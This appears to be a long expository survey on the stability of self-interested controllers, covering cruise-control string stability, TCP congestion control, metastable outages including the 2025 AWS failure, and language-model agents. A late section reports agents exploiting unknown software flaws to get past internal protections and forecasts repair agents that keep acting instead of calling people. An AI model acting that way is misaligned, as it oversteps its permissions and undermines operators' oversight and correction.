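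Breaking an announced plan does more immediate damage. With the bands of 1 and 1.2, if plant two departs from its path by 2, it can push plant one off course by 1.2. Plant one may then leave its own band through no fault of its own, and any other neighbours that relied on that band can be disturbed too. The disturbance still fades once plant two returns to its path, because the product of the gains is below 1, but in the meantime the limits on states and inputs are no longer guaranteed. When agents plan in turn, a single departure can cause a collision or an overload at once, because the others have left no spare room.

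Neighbours can detect a broken plan by comparing the announced path with what they measure. They can then disconnect the agent that broke it, or stop relying on its announcements and allow for the worst it could do, which requires wider margins and leaves less usable capacity. A misstated need is harder to detect, because a unit that has exaggerated its need for steam will still use the steam it receives as announced, and its neighbours can't tell how much a shortage would have hurt it.

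### What agents must reveal and obey

Each method lets agents keep their own objectives but needs some information from them and limits what they do. Methods that need less information tend to leave more capacity unused or require agents to react less strongly.

| Method | What each agent reveals | What each agent must obey | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-gain limit | An upper bound on its gain | The bound, including after retuning | Weak reactions, especially with many agents |
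| Tolerance around announced plans | Its planned path, to its neighbours | The band around that path | Caution, joint design and compatible starting plans |
| Planning in turn | Its planned path, to everyone sharing a limit | The order of planning and the others' current plans | Waiting, and a division that may stay unfair |
| Prices on shared limits | Its demand at each price | Its stated demand at the final price | Many rounds, with a risk of overload if they stop early |
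| Bargaining | Its costs with and without a deal | The agreed plan and payments | Needs enforcement and a separate proof of stability |
| Selfish planning with a stability test | Its plans, and enough about its costs for the test | Limits on its weights, and the equilibrium plan | Looser control of its own deviations |
| Selfish planning with a final penalty | Its model and objective | The jointly calculated penalty | New calculations when any agent changes |
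| Selfish planning with a stability filter | Its state, model and plan | The filter's corrections | Temporary losses, and an authority above the agents |

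## Cars with adaptive cruise control on one road

Drivers on a motorway also share a system, but they don't agree on plans, prices or limits before setting off. Many new cars have adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed on a clear road. When there is a car ahead, it measures the distance and adjusts the speed to keep a gap that the driver has chosen. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, note that commercial systems focus on safety and comfort rather than on overall traffic efficiency. ACC can meet these local objectives in each car while light braking at the front of a line of such cars grows along the line until cars further back stop.

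### How a small slowdown grows

Suppose one car briefly slows by 3 mph, and each car behind it slows by 1.1 times as much as the car in front. The tenth car back slows by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as much as the first, which is about 7.8 mph. The thirtieth would have to slow by 52 mph, so in traffic moving at 50 mph it stops. If each car instead slowed by 0.9 times as much as the one in front, the tenth would slow by only about 1 mph.

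Engineers call a line of vehicles string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass from car to car. This is a stricter requirement than local stability. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) defines a following car as locally stable if it returns to its proper gap while the car ahead drives at a constant speed.

On an open road, each car reacts only to traffic ahead, so a disturbance never returns to the car that started it. A finite line of locally stable cars therefore settles eventually and is stable by an eigenvalue test, even if the last car has to stop in the meantime. On a circular track, the disturbance returns to its source, and the whole system can become unstable if the cars amplify it. The system stays stable if every disturbance shrinks on its way around the loop, which is the small-gain condition.

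Slow reactions cause the amplification. A car that keeps a time gap of 0.8 seconds follows more closely at lower speeds. If the car ahead slows by 6 mph (2.7 metres per second) and stays at the new speed, the follower should end up 0.8 × 2.7 = 2.2 metres closer. But if the follower takes two seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 5.4 metres. The follower must then drive more slowly than the car ahead until it regains the extra 3.2 metres, and the next car must respond to this larger slowdown.

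### What one car needs to be string stable

Korbmacher and colleagues give a general condition for small deviations from steady driving. They write a car's acceleration as

a × (deviation in gap) + b × (deviation in own speed) + c × (deviation in the speed of the car ahead).

The car is locally stable if a is positive and b is negative, and string stable if it also satisfies b² − c² ≥ 2a. In the simplest model, a car adjusts its speed towards the speed that suits its current gap, with a response time τ. This car is locally stable at any time gap T, but string stable only if T is at least 2τ. A car with a response time of one second would therefore need a gap of at least two seconds.

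Real systems also react to the difference in speed between the two cars. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) use the model

acceleration = k₁(gap − η − T × own speed) + k₂(speed of the car ahead − own speed),

where η is the gap at a standstill and k₁ and k₂ are gains. If the sensors have no delay, the general condition becomes

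k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2.

A longer gap and a stronger reaction to the car ahead both help, whereas on the shared link strong reactions caused the swings. An ACC system that reacts gently gives a smooth ride, but it lets the gap shrink too far and has to slow more later.

If the sensors take longer than T to register a change, no choice of gains, however high, makes the model string stable, because the gap has already shrunk by more than the permitted amount before the car begins to respond.

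### Tests of cars on sale

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two makers over more than 1,200 miles. In each test, a lead car drove a set pattern of speeds, such as alternating between 55 and 49 mph, and the test car followed with its ACC on. They recorded both cars with accurate GPS receivers and fitted the model above, with a sensor delay, to the data for each test car's shortest and longest gap settings.

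All seven models were string unstable at both settings. With the fitted values, the left-hand side of the condition is between 0.30 and 0.89, well below the required minimum of 2. The fitted delays, about 0.15 to 1 second, make the requirement even stricter.

A further experiment measured the amplification directly, without relying on the fitted model. Seven identical cars followed a lead car at 50 mph, all at their shortest gap setting, and the lead car slowed to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one in front. The last fell below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its ACC, and the system handed control back to the driver. The slowdown had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph, an average factor of about 1.23 per car. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 mph, so it underestimated the instability.

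In simulations with the fitted models, the longest gap setting slowed the growth for most cars but did not stop it. The reason is visible in the model used in the eight-car experiment, where the longest setting raises the time gap from 0.82 to 2.05 seconds but halves the strength of the reaction to speed differences. The left-hand side of the condition therefore rises only from 0.59 to 0.74.

Korbmacher and colleagues describe similar results from other tests. In Sweden in 2020, researchers tested five cars from four makers and found clear signs of string instability, with response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. A 2021 test of ten cars in Hungary confirmed the instability. When seven cars with ACC drove almost 500 km together on public roads, lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable and risked collisions.

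The evidence on longer gaps is less consistent. Data from OpenACC, a database of several such experiments, indicate that longer gap settings promoted string stability, while Gunter and colleagues found every car unstable even at its longest setting. An unstable system may still damp some disturbances, as Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found for lines of moderate length when they modelled a 2015 electric car in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*.

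These tests date from 2021 or earlier, and makers may have changed their controllers since. Korbmacher and colleagues still concluded in their 2025 review that commercial systems were not string stable.

The results do not establish that ACC makes traffic worse, because human drivers also amplify disturbances. In a 2008 experiment, 22 people drove around a circular track with no obstacles, and small fluctuations in their speeds grew into a jam. Gunter and colleagues did not compare the ACC cars with human drivers, and they caution that commercial ACC may amplify disturbances less than people do. But the tests contradict early simulations, some of which predicted that traffic jams would almost disappear if a fifth of cars had suitable ACC. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, real systems must handle sensor delays, slow actuators and uneven roads, which change the stability analysis.

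### Longer gaps

A longer gap gives a car more time to react, but the gap needed can be large. With the gains from its shortest setting, the car in the eight-car experiment would need a gap of about 2.5 seconds if its sensors had no delay, and at least 3.5 seconds with the fitted delay of 0.95 seconds.

Such gaps reduce how many cars a lane can carry. At 50 mph, if each car takes up another 8 metres for its length and standstill distance, a lane can carry about 2,300 cars per hour with gaps of 1.2 seconds and about 1,500 with gaps of 2 seconds. The smoother flow may recover some of this loss, because stop-and-go waves also keep a lane below its theoretical capacity.

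The main drawback for the individual driver is that other cars move into the gap. Each one sets the driver back by a car length and a gap, typically a couple of seconds, and the ACC has to slow down to restore the gap. The driver benefits little from the damping, which mainly helps the cars behind.

### Communication between cars

Cooperative ACC adds a radio link, so a car can learn that another has changed speed before its own sensors detect it. A car can also respond to several vehicles ahead. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) describes a controller that uses their positions and speeds. The driver at the back can then begin to slow gently before the wave arrives.

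This allows much shorter gaps. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) simulates such a system on a standard test cycle with aggressive driving. In the simulation, disturbances grew along the line at a time gap of 0.2 seconds, but not at gaps above about 0.4 seconds. A real system would also need a safe response to lost messages.

Buyers of cooperative ACC have to pay for equipment that is of little use until other cars have it too. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review, cites an estimate that cooperative ACC could raise the capacity of a lane to about 4,000 vehicles per hour, but only if every vehicle had it. Carmakers would also have to agree on what their cars transmit and trust the data they receive. Korbmacher and colleagues consider cooperative ACC the most effective solution in theory but doubt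 that it will become widespread soon.

### A few cars that absorb waves

A single car can damp a wave for everyone behind it by driving at a steady speed and letting the gap ahead vary. Suppose the car ahead drives 5 metres per second below the average speed for 20 seconds, then 5 metres per second above it for another 20. A follower that holds the average speed loses 100 metres of gap in the first period and regains it in the second, so it has to start with 100 metres more than the minimum safe gap.

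The fewer cars with adaptive cruise control there are, the more of a disturbance each one has to absorb. If 24 human drivers each amplify a disturbance by a factor of 1.1, together they make it almost ten times larger. A single car with adaptive cruise control among 25 must then pass on no more than about a tenth of the disturbance that reaches it, or waves will still grow along the road.

In an experiment on a circular track, one controlled car among about 20 human drivers reduced the variance of speeds by 50% to 80% and fuel consumption by 20% to 40%, as Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) recount in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*. But a circular track with one lane is a favourable setting, because no one can move into the gap ahead of the controlled car, and that car affects the same few drivers repeatedly.

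### One hundred cars near Nashville

The CIRCLES project, a group of universities and carmakers, tested this idea in November 2022 by putting 100 controlled cars into the morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, Mcquade and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the largest mobile traffic control experiment at the time. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of weekday peak traffic data from the same stretch and finds stop-and-go waves on every day it analyses.

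A central server called the speed planner sent each car a target speed. It combined reports from the test cars with commercial traffic data that were about three minutes old. A controller in each car then decided how to drive, without communicating with the other test cars. According to Lee and colleagues, 97 of the 100 cars used a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score.

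The learned controller changed the speed and gap settings of the car's own ACC, as a driver would with the buttons on the steering wheel, rather than operating the brakes or accelerator directly. This made its control less precise, but it kept the manufacturer's safety functions and made it possible to use many more cars.

Jang and colleagues trained the controllers in a single-lane simulation. A lead vehicle replayed a trip that an instrumented car had recorded on Interstate 24. One controlled car and 24 simulated human drivers followed it. The simulated drivers' settings made them string unstable, so that waves would grow as they do on real roads.

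The first versions of the controller were optimized only for the controlled car's own fuel use and acceleration, with a penalty for unsuitable gaps added later. Some simulated cars crashed to avoid further penalties, and others left huge gaps to save fuel. Most second-version controllers worsened fuel economy. When they saved fuel for the controlled car, traffic as a whole used no less.

The third version counted the fuel use of the controlled car and all 24 cars behind it. Simulated fuel economy rose by 20% for the whole group and by 27% for the controlled car, so the controller that counted the effects on others also saved more fuel for its own car. The change of objective may not explain the entire improvement, because this version also had access to the recent speeds of the car ahead and trained over a longer horizon.

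The score of the final version fell with

- the square of the car's acceleration
- the square of the difference between its speed and the planner's target
- the average fuel use of the controlled car and the cars behind it
- gaps that were too short or too long.

This resembles a shared objective for 25 cars, although only one of them optimizes it. The penalty on gaps was necessary because stopping would otherwise have been the best way to save fuel.

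Simulations in which 4% of cars were controlled showed a trade-off between fuel and speed. In traffic with a stop-and-go wave, the deployed controller raised average fuel economy from 37.9 miles per gallon to 46 or 49, depending on the version of the speed planner. Average speed fell by about 2%, which adds about 20 seconds to a ten-mile trip. In free-flowing traffic, the controller designed for low speeds would have cut average speed by more than a quarter. The team therefore used a different controller above 60 mph, but that controller saved almost no fuel.

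### What the field data show

During the test week, 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the road recorded about 600,000 vehicle trajectories each morning. On Monday, more than 80 test cars ran their standard ACC, and on Tuesday bad weather kept the fleet off the road. The learned controllers ran from Wednesday to Friday. The speed planner's server was offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday, and on Thursday it responded slowly or not at all because a database query had become too demanding. The team fixed this for Friday, when all 100 cars ran.

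Jang and colleagues could not measure what traffic would have done without the controlled cars, and conditions varied too much to compare one day with another. So they used data from all three days to compare vehicles at different distances behind the nearest active controlled car. The speeds of vehicles close behind a controlled car varied less, and those vehicles burned fuel at a lower rate. In a separate analysis of Friday's slower traffic, a measure of the combined spread of speeds and accelerations was 29% smaller within 300 metres behind a controlled car than between 300 and 600 metres behind one.

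These patterns are consistent with the cars damping waves, but they are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Vehicles close behind a controlled car also drove more slowly on average. A slower car usually burns less fuel per second, but not necessarily less per mile. Controlled cars may also have spent more time in lanes or stretches of road where traffic already differed. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say that further analysis could change them.

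### Who pays and who benefits

Each agent on the shared link bore at least a small part of the damage it caused, but a driver whose car amplifies a traffic wave on an open road bears almost none, because the wave travels backwards to the drivers behind. That driver also suffers from waves amplified by the cars ahead, and cannot reduce that amplification by buying a better system.

Buyers are also unlikely to notice the problem. On a test drive, they can tell whether the car keeps its gap and brakes smoothly, but string instability becomes obvious only when several such cars follow one another. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the slow responses of commercial systems to makers putting comfort and smooth driving first. A maker that programmed quicker reactions or longer gaps would risk complaints about its own cars, while drivers of other brands would get most of the benefit.

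Driver comfort also limited the Nashville controllers. After feedback from drivers, the team restricted the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the previous second. According to Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page, the project's controllers, unlike conventional cruise control, are designed with the fuel consumption of all vehicles in mind. The project could choose that objective because it supplied the cars and recruited the drivers. An owner might accept such a controller for the fuel savings, but those depend on other drivers not filling the gap ahead of the car.

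A rule could require carmakers to provide string stability, which buyers don't ask for. The researchers who tested ten cars in Hungary proposed functional requirements that would ensure it. Such a rule would be easier to enforce than many other forms of coordination, because an inspector can test a car by having it follow a single leader. If no car amplifies any pattern of speed changes, no mixture of them does either, at least for the small deviations that the linear model covers. Makers would not have to share their software or agree on a common objective, but they would have to give up some comfort or accept longer gaps.

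## Senders, retries and automated repair on shared networks

Each computer on a shared network sets how much data it sends and when it resends it, without information about what the others are about to send. In October 1986, this arrangement failed between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, two sites 400 yards apart. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) reports that the rate at which data got through fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. At those rates, the time needed to send a 512-byte packet rose from about an eighth of a second to more than a minute and a half.

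### Retransmitting into a full network

A sender splits its data into packets, and the receiver acknowledges those that arrive. If no acknowledgement comes before a timer runs out, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again. This works well on a quiet network, but on a busy one packets wait in queues, and the acknowledgement may just be late. The sender then adds a second copy of a packet that is still on its way, which lengthens the queues and makes more timers run out.

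At the time, the standard for TCP, the rules that most internet senders follow, suggested waiting twice the average round-trip time before resending data. According to Jacobson, that was long enough only while the network ran at no more than 30% of its capacity. At 75%, round-trip times could vary by a factor of sixteen. He compared the needless retransmissions to "pouring gasoline on a fire".

New connections made the problem worse by sending many packets at once. In one test, a connection that started this way used 35% of the available bandwidth and wasted the rest on retransmissions, sending some of the data five times.

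Jacobson describes the network's load L, measured by the length of its queues, with a simple equation:

L(now) = N + γ × L(one interval ago).

N is new traffic, and γ is the fraction of the previous load that remains, including the retransmissions it causes. If N is 10 and γ is 0.5, the load settles at 20. If γ is 1.2, the load grows by at least 20% per interval, and it stops growing only if the senders cut back at least as quickly.

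Jacobson and Mike Karels changed the sending software and left the network as it was. In their new version of TCP for Berkeley Unix, the retransmission timer allows for variation in the round-trip time, and the sender waits longer after each failed attempt (exponential backoff). A new connection starts with one packet in transit and doubles that number every round trip. When a packet is lost, the sender halves the amount of data it allows in transit, then raises it by about one packet per round trip.

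A sender could detect congestion from lost packets alone. On most paths, fewer than 1% of packets were lost to damage, so a loss nearly always meant that a queue somewhere had overflowed. Full networks already dropped packets, so nobody had to install new equipment or appoint a coordinator.

### How two senders reach an even split

Senders also share a link fairly when each raises its rate by a fixed amount and cuts it by a fixed fraction. *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) explains why, using an example of two senders that receive the same signal each round, indicating only whether the link is overloaded.

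Suppose the link can carry 12 packets per round and the senders start at 2 and 8. Each adds 1 per round until the total exceeds 12. They go to 3 and 9, which fills the link exactly, and then to 4 and 10, which overloads it. Both halve their rates, to 2 and 5, and start adding again.

| | Sender A | Sender B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| After the first cut | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| After the second cut | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
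| After the third cut | 2.75 | 3.5 | 0.75 |
| After the fourth cut | 2.875 | 3.25 | 0.375 |

When both senders add 1 to their rates, the gap between their rates stays the same. When both halve their rates after an overload, the gap halves too. This works although neither sender knows the other's rate, the link's capacity or the number of senders. By contrast, the best-responding agents in the earlier shared-link example had to know how many others there were to choose a safe step.

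Other simple rules lack this property. If both senders add and subtract fixed amounts, the gap between them stays at 6. If both multiply instead, for example by 1.1 to increase and by 0.5 to decrease, sender B always has four times as much as sender A. Chiu and Jain proved that among linear rules based only on this yes-or-no signal, the decrease must be by a fraction and the increase must include a fixed amount. Jacobson also rejected increasing by multiplication because a network fills up easily but takes a long time to clear. Senders that speed up exponentially are bound to overshoot, so their rates would swing wildly.

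Once the two senders are nearly even, their total keeps climbing from about 6 to just over 12 and dropping back, so on average they use about three quarters of the link. Smaller increases would reduce the overshoot but slow the recovery after a cut. More senders make the overshoot larger because each adds 1 in the same round.

The proof assumes all the senders receive the signal and react to it together. Chiu and Jain write that convergence "cannot be guaranteed" if the delays differ greatly, and they leave the effect of delay an open question. The textbook chapter *Dynamics of TCP* uses the same halving argument but calls it suspect to assume that both senders lose packets at the same time. Later designs also changed the signal. According to Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*, a 1994 version of TCP called Vegas treated growing delay as a warning before any packet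 was lost, and Google's BBR is among the later methods that take delay into account.

### Senders that tune the rule for themselves

The even split depends on both senders following the same rule, and either can gain by breaking it. If sender A adds 2 per round and sender B still adds 1, their rates approach a ratio of two to one. Sender A gets the same advantage if it keeps adding 1 but cuts its rate by only a quarter after an overload. A user who follows the rule exactly can still get three quarters of the link by opening three connections against another user's one.

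If sender B also adds 2, the split is even again, but the senders now overshoot by up to 4 packets instead of 2. Each has a reason to be more aggressive than the other, but both do worse if the network drops more of their packets as a result.

Aggressive senders do more damage when their behaviour does little harm to themselves. *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (Akella, Seshan and colleagues, 2002) analysed a game in which every sender adjusts its congestion control to maximize its own throughput. The Nash equilibria were reasonably efficient with an older version of TCP and simple queues, but very inefficient with newer versions. The newer versions recover more easily when several packets are lost at once. This helps each sender individually, but it probably also explains the inefficiency, because a sender that suffers less from overshooting has less reason to hold back,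 and that restraint had protected all the senders.

Akella and colleagues found that a simple change to the routers could restore efficiency. Their mechanism builds on CHOKe, in which a router compares an arriving packet with one picked at random from the queue and drops both if they come from the same sender. A sender that fills more of the queue therefore loses more of its packets, and the router needs no record of who sent what. Shenker's *Making Greed Work in Networks* also assumes selfish users and places all central control in the switches. In his model, the result of users' selfishness depends crucially on the order in which the switches serve them.

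Router rules of this kind, like the charge for using the shared link, can remove the incentive to take too much. They work only where a single owner or standard controls the bottleneck and the router can tell the senders apart.

### One request becomes 64

TCP limits how much data a sender puts on a link, but not how much work its requests cause at the other end. A short request can start a long database search, so servers can be overloaded while the links between them are half empty. Programs that call a server also resend failed requests, much as TCP resends lost data.

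Retrying a failed request up to three times works well for one program facing occasional random faults. If each attempt fails one time in ten, independently of the others, four attempts reduce the failure rate to one in ten thousand. But if requests fail because the server is overloaded, the attempts aren't independent, and each one adds to the overload.

Retries multiply when one program calls another. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, describes an overloaded database beneath three layers of software. The program in the user's browser calls a front-end server, which calls a back-end server, which calls the database. If each layer allows three retries after its first attempt, its designer sees only a modest limit, but a single click can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database.

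A small excess is enough to start the process. In another of Google's examples, a server can handle 10,000 requests per second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which clients resend a second later on top of the next 10,100. The server then rejects 200, then 300, and so on. If rejecting requests uses enough of the server's capacity, it may remain overloaded even after users' demand drops to 9,000 requests per second.

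Google's remedies resemble Jacobson's. Callers should wait exponentially longer between attempts and add a random amount to each wait, so that callers whose requests failed at the same time don't all retry at once. Only one layer should retry where possible. Capping the retries from a whole server, for example at 60 per minute, limits the damage better than capping the retries for each request. If retries added at most 10% to the traffic leaving each layer, three layers would multiply the load by at most 1.33 instead of 64.

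A server can also waste capacity on requests whose callers have stopped waiting. If a caller gives up after 10 seconds and its request spends 11 seconds in a queue, processing it is useless. Google therefore recommends passing the deadline along with the request, so that every layer can drop it once the deadline has passed.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Removing the cause of a failure usually ends it, but some overloads continue after their cause is gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gave these failures their name and described a common pattern behind examples from years of operating large systems. A temporary trigger overloads the system, and the system's own reaction keeps it overloaded. Brooker (2021) welcomed the work but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineers and researchers in several other fields already knew such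 problems well.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, use a small model to show how this happens. A server can process 35 requests per time step and receives 30 new ones. The caller's software resends any unanswered request every four steps.

Suppose a brief surge leaves 100 requests in the queue. A new request then waits about three steps, so nobody retries, and the queue shrinks by 5 per step until it is gone. If the surge leaves 200, a new request waits more than five steps, so its caller sends it twice. Within a few steps, 60 requests arrive per step, but the server can process only 35. The queue now grows by 25 per step even though new demand is back at its normal 30, and as waits lengthen, callers retry more often. Much of the server's work is answering second copies of requests it has already answered.

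The same system is therefore stable after a small disturbance and unstable after a larger one. A test that uses only small deviations, like the eigenvalue tests for the chemical plants, would not detect this instability.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. They attribute at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade to metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures. Engineers' mistakes and hidden software bugs triggered about 45%, and surges in load triggered about 35%. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted more than three days. In over half of the cases, engineers had to turn work away before the system could recover.

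These figures come from incidents serious enough for a public report, and Huang and colleagues had to use their judgement where a report was vague. The figures show that the pattern recurs in severe outages, but not how often ordinary systems fail this way.

Operators accept the risk because the vulnerable arrangement is usually the efficient one. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests per second. If a cache of recent answers handles 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 per second. If the cache then fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining mathematical models, simulators and test versions of a service to predict when it becomes vulnerable.

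### Components that undo each other's repairs

Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace metastable failures to components that each recover well alone but disturb one another while recovering. They proved that, in their model, such a failure requires a cycle of components in which each can make matters worse for the next. Whether a system with such a cycle fails depends on the order and timing of the components' actions. In the server example, the callers' retries lengthen the queue, and the longer queue causes more retries. The failure disappears if the callers use exponential backoff, or if the server keeps new requests in a separate queue and serves them first.

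The cycle can be hard to find because it may run through something that no designer modeled. Farahbakhsh and colleagues recount an incident that began when an air conditioner failed. A server overheated, so a temperature controller put it to sleep. The program that distributed work detected that the server was idle and sent it more work, which kept it overheating. One program measured temperature and the other measured load, and each responded correctly to what it measured.

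They also obtained an internal report from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. The platform used a program called a cluster manager to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server regularly sent the manager a signal called a heartbeat. When a server's heartbeats stopped, the manager put that server to sleep and woke another.

After several servers crashed, the remaining ones were so overloaded that they missed heartbeats. The manager classified them as failed and put them to sleep. Sleep took effect immediately, but waking a replacement took longer. In the meantime, fewer servers shared the work, so more of them missed heartbeats. By the time the replacements were awake, they were overloaded too. The number of active servers kept oscillating even after the crashed ones had recovered.

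Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that wakes the replacement first and delays the order to sleep. The delay must be longer than the time needed to wake a server plus the time the manager waits before declaring a heartbeat missing. If these take 60 and 10 seconds, the delay must be more than 70 seconds. They proved that this version always recovers once the crashes stop, provided that servers resume sending heartbeats as soon as enough of them are active. The proof covers a model of the system, not the platform's own software. To make this repair, the designer doesn't need to know why heartbeats go missing, only that putting a server to sleep can do harm and waking one can't.

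### The AWS outage of October 2025

A large outage at AWS, which rents computing services to other companies, involved a conflict between automated programs and an overload that continued after the conflict ended. The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 in the company's Northern Virginia region and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, failed first.

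Other programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. A program called the DNS Planner regularly draws up a plan that lists which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, work independently to put the latest plan into effect, so that the others can carry on if one fails. That night, two of them collided:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but unusual delays held it up.
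2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of these everywhere.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's regional address and replaced the newer plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
4. The second Enactor then cleaned up by deleting plans much older than its own, including the old plan that was now in force.

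The deletion left DynamoDB's address record empty, and no Enactor could apply another plan. Engineers had to repair the record by hand and restored all the DNS information by 2:25 a.m.

This failure involved conflicting automation, not AI. One program acted on information that had gone out of date while it worked. Competing objectives weren't the cause, since the Enactors had one owner and one goal. The stability proof for cooperative control doesn't cover this case because it applies only when every proposal starts from the same current plan. Checking whether the plan was current at the moment of writing, not only at the start, would have kept the old plan from being applied.

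Repairing DynamoDB did not end the outage. AWS runs customers' virtual machines on physical servers, and a management program must hold a current "lease" on each server before it can start new virtual machines there. Renewing a lease requires DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. When the database returned, the management programs tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure because it continued after its trigger was gone. Engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting incoming work and restarting selected management programs. This emptied the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

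The recovery then caused a third problem. A backlog delayed the network settings for newly started machines, and the load balancers, which distribute traffic, put some of these machines into service before they could communicate. Health checks alternately failed and passed on sound machines, so the system kept removing them and bringing them back. This switching overloaded the health checkers, and their late results set off an automatic measure that took whole groups of machines out of service. As in the Iberian blackout, protective equipment disconnected capacity that the system needed. The connection errors ended after engineers switched the measure off at 9:36 a.m.

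AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw. It also said it would test the lease recovery process, add throttling based on queue length, and limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during such a failover. The throttling is close to what Jacobson had senders do in 1988.

### AI agents that repair services

Operators have begun to consider giving repair work to AI agents. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) discusses Boris Tane's proposal that agents respond first to every alert, fix what they can and call a person only for problems they can't solve. Tane has founded a company based on the idea.

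Hochstein regards this as an unusually complex kind of control automation. The complexity lets an agent handle many more situations than a fixed program can, but it also makes the agent's behaviour harder to predict. He expects agents to repair many incidents, but fears the one they can't repair, in which they keep trying instead of calling for help and make the problem worse. People would then have to understand both the original fault and the agents' changes, perhaps while the agents continued to act against them.

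This is a forecast, and Hochstein cites no outage in which it has happened. His evidence that agents can act in unforeseen ways comes from security incidents at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, where agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal protections and complete their tasks. Those incidents did not involve overload or conflicting repairs. Conventional software caused the documented cloud failures described here, so they show how repair agents could conflict, but not how often they will.

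Language-model agents fit the conditions for some of these failures. An agent that retries a failed tool adds a layer of retries above those already in the software. If it also makes four attempts, the 64 attempts in Google's example become 256. An agent that sends dozens of requests at once can use up its own request allowance and then spend the rest of its time retrying. The remedies for ordinary callers, such as backoff and a cap on total retries, would work here too, but the cap has to include the agent's own retries.

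Slow repairs carry a different risk. An agent may investigate for several minutes before it acts, while autoscalers, load balancers and other agents change the system. Its diagnosis can then be as outdated as the first Enactor's check. To guard against this, the agent or the software that carries out its commands can check the state again immediately before each change.

Limits on an agent's actions are useful because they don't require anyone to predict its reasoning. An operator can require a replacement to be running before an agent shuts anything down, as in the redesigned cluster manager, or restrict how much capacity an agent can remove. But the limit AWS announced applies to each load balancer separately. If ten repair agents are each allowed to remove 5% of a service's capacity and all misread the same alarm, together they can remove half of it.

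## Language-model agents drawing on limited capacity and reserves

Repair agents that retry failed requests add load to a service much as older software does. Language-model agents may also have to decide how much of a shared resource to request, and researchers have begun to test how well groups of agents do this. Most of the tests are simple games in which agents compete for a fixed capacity or draw on a reserve that refills slowly. They measure how often the agents exceed the capacity or how far they deplete the reserve, rather than whether the closed loop is stable.

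### Seven small models and one resource

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents compete for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. The agents could represent electric cars at a few charging points or medical devices on one wireless channel. Each agent ran one of six language models (two ran the same one). The models had 124 million to 410 million parameters, small enough to run on a device without an internet connection. The agents did not know the resource's capacity or how many agents there were.

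Each round has four steps:

1. The agent's model receives a list of how many agents tried to use the resource in recent rounds, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next number.
2. A separate program, which knows the capacity, adds up the probabilities that the model gives to all the numbers within capacity. The sum, f, is the model's forecast that there will be room.
3. The agent tries to use the resource with probability p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f). An agent with p = 1 follows its forecast, and an agent with p = 0 does the opposite.
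4. If demand is within capacity, the agents that tried score +1 and the others score −1. If demand exceeds capacity, the agents that held back score +1 and the others score −1.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication. Learning changes only p, and the language models themselves stay the same.

| Level | Agents | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin flips, each with a probability of capacity ÷ 7 | Calculation |
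| 2 | Identical models that learn | Calculation |
| 3 | Different models that all follow their forecasts | 20 runs of 500 rounds at each capacity |
| 4 | Different models that learn | 20 runs of 500 rounds at each capacity |
| 5 | Different models that learn and form groups | 20 runs of 500 rounds at each capacity |

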